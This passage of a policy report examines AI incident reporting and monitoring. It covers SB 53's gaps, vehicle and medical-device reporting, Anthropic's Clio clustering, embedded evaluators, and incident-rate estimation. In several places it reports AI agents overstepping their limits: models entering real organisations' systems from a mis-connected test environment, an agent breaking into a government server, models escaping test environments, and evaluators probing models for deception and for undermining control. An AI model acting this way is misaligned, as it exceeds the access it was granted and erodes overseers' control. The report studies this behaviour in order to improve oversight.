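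The report would also have gone to the wrong government. SB 53 allows California to pass reports to its own legislature, governor and agencies, and to the US federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Australia's government plans to introduce its own AI safety law in 2027.

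The warning then moved slowly inside the Australian government, and a shorter legal deadline for OpenAI would not have sped it up. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. It took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity coordinator.

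### Road vehicles: hundreds of reports

Some older reporting systems receive far more reports, partly because the events that trigger a report are easier to recognise. Since June 2021, the US vehicle regulator NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes. Its order also covers cars whose software steers and brakes while a human driver supervises.

Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with fully automated vehicles also file monthly reports on lesser crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage. Both requirements apply only if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash, whether or not it was at fault. NHTSA has received hundreds of reports a year on fully automated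 vehicles alone.

The order does not require companies to report dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in Austin. If reports under the order had been NHTSA's only source, it might not have learned of that problem until a car hit a child.

The number of reports also depends on how easily a company learns of crashes. Some cars automatically send crash data to their manufacturer. Other manufacturers may find out only if a customer complains, so their systems can look safer than they are. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash and the software version confidential. NHTSA's staff can still read these, but an outside researcher may not be able to tell whether two crashes involved the same software.

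### Medical devices: millions of reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports a year about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Most of these reports don't involve AI. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It also has to report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

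Hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. In AI terms, hospitals are deployers and manufacturers are providers, so the FDA receives reports from both. It also collects reports of near misses. SB 53 does not require reports from deployers or reports of near misses.

With so many reports, it is hard to find the ones that involve AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices already known to use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third of the total, did not contain enough information to tell.

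Some failures never lead to a report. A nurse will probably notice if an infusion pump stops. But if software overlooks a small tumour on a scan, the hospital may not find out for a year, and by then the doctor may not connect the late diagnosis with the software. The FDA warns that the database is incomplete and that nobody should use it to calculate how often a device fails.

Until 2019 the FDA also let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. These summaries covered millions of events, and the FDA kept them out of the public database. They saved work for manufacturers and the FDA, but a surgeon who checked the database could have badly underestimated how often a device had failed.

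### What the AI laws leave out

Near misses are the largest gap in the AI laws. The Medicare breach was a near miss, at least for patients. So were three cases that Anthropic found in July 2026 when it reviewed 141,000 of its test logs. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told California lawmakers that someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organisations while still treating the exercise as a test. Snow, from Cal OES, said at the same hearing that the public knew about such incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

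The reporting rules also miss small harms, however many there are. If faulty AI billing agents overcharged six million people by $200 each (illustrative figures), the total would be $1.2 billion. That exceeds the threshold in SB 53, but the law counts only damage from a single incident. Overcharging by mistake is also not among the causes the law lists, so it would not qualify even if a lawyer might argue that one bad software update made it a single incident. The EU's definition has no minimum total, but each customer's $200 loss would hardly count as serious harm to property.

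Deployers' failures mostly go unreported too. SB 53 places its reporting duty on the model's developer. If a pharmacy chain gives a sound model an outdated list of drug interactions, and the resulting advice puts a customer in hospital, the chain has no duty to report to Cal OES, and the developer may never hear about it. The EU requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, but a chatbot that answers questions about medicines may not legally count as high-risk.

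### How wide should the trigger be?

Supporters of narrow triggers worry that too many reports would overwhelm the people who read them. If Cal OES received a report every time an agent opened a file it should not have, it could easily miss the few that mattered. Each report also takes time to write, and one that describes an unrepaired weakness could help attackers if it leaked. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the law leaves room for experiment because it builds rules around demonstrated risks and avoids rigid technical requirements.

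That last argument depends on the reports demonstrating the risks. A law that requires reports only after an injury will miss faults that have so far been harmless by luck. The agent in Australia could make a government server run its commands, and the harm depended largely on which files the server held. If the agent had used the same method on a server full of patient records, it might have affected millions of people.

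One company's report can also lead others to look for the same problem. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had not disclosed it, which SB 53 would have allowed, Anthropic might not have found its own three cases. This is probably the best argument for requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents, but it depends on the recipient of the reports warning other companies, which confidentiality rules can make difficult.

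Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. That was a fair description, but the state cannot rely on voluntary accounts, because companies choose what to disclose and can stop. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had nothing to disclose.

A wider reporting trigger need not take up much more time if the team receiving the reports sorts them before reading them closely. Suppose that 20 incidents in a year reveal serious faults in AI agents, and that two of them injure someone (all figures here are illustrative). A law that requires reports only of injuries would bring in two reports. A law that covers every unauthorised entry into a computer system would bring in 3,000, including all 20. Reading each one closely would take three hours, or 9,000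 hours for all of them, which is more than five people's work for a year. But the team could spend five minutes on each report and pick 200 to read closely. The sorting would take 250 hours and the close reading 600, which together is about half of one person's working year. Even if the sorting missed a quarter of the serious cases, the team would find 15 of the 20.

Five minutes is enough to review a report only if the form collects the right information. A reviewer would want to know whether the agent acted without instructions, what it could have accessed, how many other deployments use the same model and whether the company has fixed the fault. The four items California requires cover little of this.

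Singer and colleagues say that how incident information is sorted is one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their report supports the general approach of SB 53. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the matter, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

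NHTSA's order combines wide coverage with quick warning by requiring companies to report serious crashes within days and minor ones monthly. An AI law could do the same by requiring reports of injuries within 72 hours and a monthly list of near misses. The list should go into the same database as the other reports, so that the team does not repeat the FDA's mistake with its summaries.

Support for wider reporting grew after the summer's break-ins. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the state published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The announcement, *Governor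 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

These are proposals, and the announcement does not specify which new events companies would have to report. Lawmakers could lower the number of deaths and the amount of damage that count as catastrophic, but that would still leave out the Medicare breach, which injured nobody and caused little measurable damage. To cover it, they would have to base the reporting requirement on what the AI system did, such as entering a computer system without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed.

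## What AI companies can see in their own data

Even when the law requires reports, a company can report only the failures it notices. A large provider has a fuller record of how people use its models than any regulator does. No staff could read it all, so software picks out the few conversations that a person will look at.

### From one message to a month of logs

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy chain's chatbot which painkillers are dangerous to mix with alcohol. Most people who ask this want to stay safe, but a few may mean harm. The provider's first check, made while the customer waits, uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier scores the question before the model answers, and the answer before the customer sees it. It has to be fast and cheap enough to run on every message, and it looks only for kinds of harm that the provider defined in advance.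 If the score is high, the provider can block the answer or flag the conversation.

Flagged conversations go to a slower check that uses more computing power. It might find that the customer mentioned a new prescription a few messages earlier, and drop the flag. Human reviewers read some of the remaining conversations, and the size of their team limits how many.

The provider also searches its stored logs from time to time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this can reveal failures that the real-time classifiers cannot detect. But a provider can only search logs it has kept. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has "zero retention" agreements with some organisations and leaves their conversations out of its analyses.

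Classifiers and log searches work best when somebody already knows what to look for. To find problems nobody has thought of, a provider needs a way to see what its users are doing in general.

### Clio: grouping conversations by topic

In December 2024 Anthropic published a method for this that doesn't require anyone to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

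1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
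3. A larger model reads 50 summaries from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a short description that set the group apart from its neighbours.
4. The larger model sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of groups.

Before an analyst sees the results, Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes groups whose descriptions contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost roughly $49 at 2024 prices, so money is not the main obstacle.

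To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful or unethical topics, it matched 84%. The researchers suspect that Claude's reluctance to write harmful conversations lowered the quality of the second set, and some of its topics also overlapped. Even so, a monitoring team cares most about harmful conversations. Real conversations are also messier than ones written by a model for a test. When staff checked 200 real conversations by hand, they judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate, though some summaries of long conversations omitted part of the user's request.

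Clio has been most useful for finding patterns across many accounts. In one case, a large number of accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers by looking for groups of conversations that the classifiers flagged often but a separate model rated as harmless. The classifiers had been flagging people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage their characters could do.

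For this safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's safety team can therefore find small groups that its other analysts, and the public, never see.

Clio is much less useful for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues say that it would miss an isolated case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a kind of behaviour is absent.

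The accuracy figures also measure only whether Clio gets the topic right, not whether it can tell a good answer from a bad one, as Anthropic acknowledges in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). A model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. It also tends to overstate small problems, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a group about "overconfidence". Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. A figure like OpenAI's for conversations about suicide needs a fixed definition.

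### What companies have published since

Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and publishes regular reports on how people use Claude for work. Its January report (Anthropic, 2026) covered requests made through Claude's programming interface (API) as well as conversations on Anthropic's website. Much of the use of Claude inside other companies' products goes through an API, so the report covers some of that use too.

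Google's *Urania* (2025) describes a way to group conversations with a stronger privacy guarantee, differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied this method to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. Under their limit, written as ε ≤ 0.04, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any published statistic by at most about 4%.

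The guarantee covers single conversations, not everything one person has said. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the same mathematics allows the probability to change by a factor of about seven. Clio has no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

Google's study has limited value for monitoring harm because it compares five kinds of use, such as marketing and education, and leaves out conversations that fit none of them. If people were misusing the image tools in some new way, the study could easily have left out their conversations.

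### How a minimum group size can hide a harm

Suppose a chatbot gets the dose wrong for one brand of insulin pen, and 200 people ask it about that pen in a month (all figures are illustrative). The provider publishes only groups of at least 1,000 users, so it either drops this group or merges it into a larger one, such as 40,000 people asking about diabetes. The people with the pen make up 0.5% of the larger group. If a model describes that group after reading 50 summaries chosen at random, there is a 22% chance that at least one concerns the pen, and one summary in 50 would hardly change the description.

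Sampling makes the problem worse because the minimum applies only to the conversations in the study. If the provider studies one conversation in 200, it can expect just one from the people with the pen. A mistake would have to affect about 200,000 people before 1,000 of them appeared in the sample.

A lower minimum would reveal more small harms, but it would also make it easier to identify the people in a group. When Anthropic released data from three outside studies in August 2026, it tested this risk by giving privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording in its description. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums "substantially", which is reasonable for privacy but will hide more small harms like the insulin one.

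The right minimum group size depends on the subject. Anthropic points out in its appendix that narrowing a group down to twenty people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. The insulin case is difficult because the information is sensitive and the people involved could be badly hurt.

If the provider already suspects the pen, it can publish a count instead of a group. It could use a classifier to count how many different people asked about the pen, then add random noise to the total. With ε = 0.04 for this one count, the noise would be less than 75 in 95% of cases, so a true figure of 200 would usually come out between 125 and 275. That would be enough to show there was a problem without revealing whether any particular person had asked. It would be sensible for authorised staff to search for small groups without a minimum group size, then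 publish noisy counts of the harms they find. The choice of what to count could still reveal information, so somebody would need to review it.

### Failures that people report first

Sometimes a user or an engineer notices a failure before any software detects it. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, measured how often this happened at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other companies. They collected incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that Microsoft had resolved or brought under control. They included an incident if it involved a generative AI service or had a term such as "GPT" in its title. They compared these hundreds of thousands of incidents with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

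People reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services and 13.7% of those in the other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of alerts from the generative AI monitors, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

Part of the reason was that many of the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. For example, one monitor raised an alert if more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. That can detect a service that has stopped working, but a confident wrong answer doesn't count as a failed request. Chen and colleagues note that users often report such answers.

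The study mostly covers unreliable services and provides little information about harm to users. Of the severe incidents the researchers examined closely, about half involved slow or unavailable services, and 35.7% involved failed deployments, meaning failures to get a model or its hardware running. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including content filters that let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests.

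Monitors probably missed more than 38.3% of failures, because the database leaves out any that neither a person nor a monitor detected. They may well have improved since February 2024, but the study still gives providers a good reason to take complaints seriously. Reports from people were more likely to go to the wrong team first, and those incidents took longer to resolve.

### What a provider cannot see

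A provider's logs end with the conversation, so in the insulin example they would not show whether anyone injected the wrong dose. In its June report on Claude's economic effects, Anthropic (2026) said it had previously "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". In April 2026 it launched a survey asking people about their work and what they expect from AI. A survey can help with such questions, but it may miss harm from bad answers, because the people harmed may not know the cause.

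Providers also know less about use through a deployer's product. Anthropic's published Clio results from 2024 excluded its business customers, as did the outside studies in 2026. A provider that analyses API requests still sees only the text that passes through its model. If the pharmacy chain's app cut off the last line of long answers, customers might never see a warning at the end, but the provider would see the complete answer in its log.

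A provider can't see its rivals' conversations. If five companies' chatbots all made the same mistake about insulin, someone would have to combine their records to learn that the problem was industry-wide.

Developers see least of how their models are used when the models are open-weight, because they receive no logs from the companies that run them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Companies choose these models because they work well, cost little and are easy to customise. The chairs consider the trend a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

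The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. That might address their worries about China, but American open-weight models would leave the same gap in monitoring. The companies that run these models can keep logs, but a regulator would have to collect them from thousands of deployers instead of a few providers.

### What companies choose to disclose

Outsiders learn about some failures because companies publish them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during staff use in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. By 16 October, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month.

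An outsider can infer little from the number 19 about how often OpenAI's agents misbehave. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agent runs OpenAI searched, what it searched for and how it chose which cases to publish.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies of Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The teams were a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, but the researchers saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number in each group.

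The Stanford lab found that over half the conversations involved people handing Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This gives a monitoring team only a rough measure of exposure, because Claude classified which tasks were consequential and nobody could check its classifications against the conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford lab's results because it suspected that the question's poor wording had produced misleading groups.

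Anthropic could review the studies for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. It said it did this only where a description showed how users had got around its safeguards, which could help others do the same. The researchers were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. But Anthropic chose researchers it already knew and trusted, and it found the pilot slow and expensive, so it isn't clear how many others will be able to do such studies.

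### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

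A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Their assignments are limited. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine efforts to align or control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

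In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessments help "protect against blind spots". It also has reasons to limit them, because assessors may see trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could use before the company has fixed it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The right to publish independently is a clear improvement on requiring that approval.

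OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

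Outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo's September paper, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that access matters because such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since it does this kind of work. But the argument is sound, because a test of a finished model cannot show what an earlier version did inside the company.

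Apollo had called for employee-level access but accepted less in November. In return, it at least has the right to explain the limits on its access publicly. This matters because a report of no problems means little if readers don't know where the evaluators were allowed to look. Redactions would also be easier to trust if every report marked each one and gave a reason for it, much as Anthropic did for the researchers who studied Claude.

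For aggregate risk, the scope of the work matters more than the redactions. Apollo and Transluce are studying OpenAI's models and tests, so they might help explain why an agent broke into a server, but they would probably never hear about 200 people with the wrong insulin dose. METR has staff at both companies and is well placed to notice if their models share a weakness, but could warn one company about the other's model only if its confidentiality agreements allowed it.

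## Turning incident counts into rates

Company logs, legal reports and press databases all give a monitoring team counts of incidents. A rising count can mean AI systems have become more dangerous, but it can also mean people are using them more or a larger share of the harm is being recorded.

### Why a count rises

The number of reports a team receives is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × chance of being reported

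The harm rate is the number of incidents per opportunity for harm. Suppose pharmacy chatbots hold one million conversations about medicines in a year, one in 10,000 leads to an incident, and one incident in ten reaches a database. That makes 100 incidents and 10 reports. If the database receives 20 reports the next year, the harm rate may have doubled, customers may have had twice as many conversations, or journalists may have found twice the share of incidents.

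A flat count can be just as misleading. If exposure triples and the harm rate halves, the number of incidents rises from 100 to 150. But if the chance of an incident being reported also falls by a third, the database still receives 10 reports.

The chance of being reported is usually the hardest of these to estimate, because Mengesha and colleagues list six steps an incident must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI played a part, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The report then has to be found and judged to be within the database's scope. If half of the remaining incidents passed each step (again illustrative), one in 64 would enter the database. If that share rose to 60% at every step, the number of reports would roughly triple with no change in harm.

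Some companies' incidents are also more likely to be recorded than others'. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, so ranking companies by number of incidents partly ranks them by press coverage.

### Finding a denominator

Self-driving cars have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 incidents involving automated vehicles in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They had to estimate the miles driven from an industry association's figures and from Waymo's announcements that its cars had passed 100 million and 200 million miles. Their estimates were about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Although the number of incidents nearly doubled, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

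The 2025 rate uses the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry's driving, 49% and 68%. The lower share alone would give a rate of about 4.4 and the higher one about 7.5, both below the earlier rate. NHTSA also changed its reporting rules in June 2025, so the two counts may not cover quite the same kinds of crash.

General-purpose AI has no standard unit of use, as driving has the mile. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several public measures of incidents, including database entries, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, and compares them with several measures of use, including numbers of users, business spending and the amount of text the models processed. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew more than fourfold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by over 80% over that period.

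The size of the fall in the incident rate depends heavily on which incidents are counted and what they are divided by. AI Incident Database entries per dollar businesses spent on model access fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's content-moderation reports per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The different periods explain only part of the gap. Spending, message volume and the amount of text processed grow at different rates, and newer models can process far more text to answer the same question.

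Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. Trout and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their analysis, and they suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. If so, part of the fall in the ratio comes from reduced reporting. They dropped the datasets one or two at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations, so no single dataset produces the result. This test would not reveal a bias that several datasets share.

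A regulator can avoid much of this guesswork by asking companies to report usage figures along with incidents. California does this for companies that test self-driving cars, but its frontier-AI law does not require incident reports to include any measure of use.

### Correcting for delay and media attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes entries in the AI Incident Database using methods that health agencies use to follow epidemics with incomplete data. It corrects for late reports and media attention as well as exposure.

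Incident counts for recent months tend to be too low because some reports have yet to arrive. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. To correct for this, an analyst uses past incidents to estimate what share of reports usually arrives within one month, two months and so on. Suppose 40% usually arrive within a month, and the database holds 8 incidents from last month. The corrected count is then 20. This method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. A deliberate search of old press coverage, like the one that produced the cluster of Kosovo entries, would break that assumption.

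Abraham and colleagues corrected for exposure by dividing self-driving incidents by the miles driven in California. The count was flat from December 2020 to November 2024 and the rate drifted down, but a trend that weak could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The level of the rate means little because some of the incidents happened outside California.

They measured media attention by how often people searched Google for "deepfake". Their model predicted 88% more deepfake incidents in the database in months when searches were one standard deviation higher, though this effect was not statistically significant. Adjusting for attention is difficult because people also search for deepfakes when deepfakes are doing more harm. An adjustment that treats all the extra searches as publicity will remove some of the real harm from the count.

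### A test against official records

Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report collisions within ten days, including those the press doesn't cover. This gave Abraham and colleagues a rare chance to check press-based data against a mandatory record. They collected 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025, and compared those since January 2019 with the officially reported collisions.

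The monthly counts in the two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Allowing for late press coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with a two-month lag, which was still not statistically significant.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated", first from the press data and then from the official data. The two sets of labels matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The paper lists 85 months for the comparison, but its stated dates span only 74, so the percentages may not be exact.

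Finally, they looked for lasting shifts in each series. The official series had five, and two of them also appeared in the press data. One of the missing shifts probably came from Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk score based on press data rose because the press covered the suspension.

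Part of the mismatch arises because the 75 incidents include some that involved Tesla cars with a human supervising and some that happened outside California, so the series would have differed even if the press had covered every crash. Several of the phases also depend on the analyst's choice of thresholds. Raising one threshold to half a standard deviation changed the phase of 26 months, a fifth of the full press series. But self-driving cars probably attract more coverage than most uses of AI. If press counts track risk this badly for robotaxis, a team should not expect them to do better for loan-scoring software.

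### Leaving the decision to experts

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide which phase a risk is in, using the statistics as one input. They tried this on the self-driving data by setting aside the Tesla incidents, concentrating on California and reading the press reports. From these reports they picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked its arrival in the state, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. They say this approach recovered two of the shifts in the official series that matter most for policy.

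That test is weak because they had already analysed the official series and knew what had happened to Cruise. The nearest shifts in the official series are in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the events they chose. No independent panel has tried the method.

They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that risk depends mainly on how far the cars drive. A monitoring team cannot assume this, because it is trying to detect changes in safety. The paper acknowledges that its experts found changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

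Expert judgement may still be the best method available where no official record exists. A better test of that judgement would use an industry that has such a record and experts who have not seen it. The experts would write down when they think the risk changed, and someone else would check their dates against the record. Small teams could do this for a few industries before relying on experts elsewhere.

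### Deepfakes, and who can act on a diagnosis

Labels for risk can spread quickly. In early 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so they needed a proxy for exposure. They used the stars that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with each star losing half its weight every two years. Stars reflect programmers' interest, but a scammer who pays for a ready-made service may never visit GitHub.

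After these adjustments, risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The paper links the jump to the release of two realistic face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But in its list of tools, the paper describes Roop as the trigger of an explosion in 2023, too late to explain the March 2022 jump. With other settings, the main jump falls in September 2021 or January 2023.

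The choice of label is even less reliable. The main analysis labels the period since March 2022 "endemic unmitigated", meaning a persistently high level that controls have not reduced. Under the six-phase rules used for cars, the same months are "endemic mitigated". When the researchers divided the data more finely, February to September 2025 became "rare mitigated", even though it had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. This happened because the exposure measure had grown so much. A minister who saw only the label could conclude that deepfakes were under control when the monthly count was at its highest.

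Even a correct diagnosis changes little if nobody can act on it. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, Uber suspended its tests, and regulators knew which company to call. Deepfake tools have no single company that can suspend them. Programmers had copied the tools thousands of times before any government had rules for them, and no regulator can recall the copies.

Platforms that host deepfakes have more control. Abraham and colleagues found that risk fell after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, which they say suggests that platforms can make a difference. But they compared the three months before the change with the three months after, and the database was then recording about one deepfake incident every three or four months, which is too little data to credit TikTok with the drop. The same kind of comparison shows risk rising sharply after Facebook launched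 a contest to improve deepfake detection, and the contest is unlikely to have caused more deepfakes.

Before working out a rate, a team should identify an organisation that could use it. For deepfake fraud, that might be a bank. The team could then choose a harm that the bank could prevent and a measure of exposure that the bank can supply, such as the number of payments to new recipients.

### Chatbots and self-harm

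The estimate that US chatbots gave about 4 million bad responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025 shows how far a team can get with public figures. Mengesha and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in missing months with straight lines.
2. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale this up to all the main chatbots, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
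3. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure for users who have such conversations to every week of both years.
4. They used OpenAI's tests to estimate the share of bad responses: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
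| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rate fell by almost half, but exposure tripled, so the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds.

Several assumptions could make these totals badly wrong. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and it may not apply to early 2024 or to other companies' chatbots, such as the companion apps popular with teenagers. The figure counts users, each of whom may have several such conversations in a week. OpenAI also tested its models on conversations it described as "challenging", where they probably fail more often than usual. It published some results only as charts or relative changes, and none for models older than GPT-4o.

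An error that stays the same from year to year distorts the trend less. If the true share of users were 0.05%, both years' totals would fall by two thirds, but the harm rate would not change, because it is the share of bad responses averaged over the year. The finding that chatbots became safer therefore depends almost entirely on one company's tests of its own models.

Suppose instead that only ChatGPT improved and that other chatbots, with about 40% of use by late 2025, still responded badly 60% of the time. The total for 2025 would then be about 5.3 million and the rate about 0.44. Chatbots would still have become safer on average, but by much less.

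Annual totals also obscure the changes within 2025. Under the original assumptions, there were about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and nearly 150,000 a week by July 2025. OpenAI then released a new model and later updated it, and by December the figure had fallen to about 29,000, slightly below the January 2024 level. A team that compared only the two annual totals would report that harm was rising, when it had been falling for months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike and reversal within a period as steady change. Quarterly figures would have shown both the rise and the fall.

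### How confident to be in a trend

Mengesha and colleagues grade their evidence in four tiers: direct measurement (Tier 1), combined proxies (Tier 2), experts' ranges (Tier 3) and no estimate (Tier 4). The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates sets the confidence in the result. For example, NHTSA's crash reports are Tier 1 but the mileage estimate is Tier 2, so the self-driving result gets "medium" confidence. The self-harm result also gets "medium" confidence, because its harm and exposure estimates are both Tier 2.

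They then put each monitoring question into one of four categories, or call it "Unclassifiable" if they cannot tell which way a trend is going:

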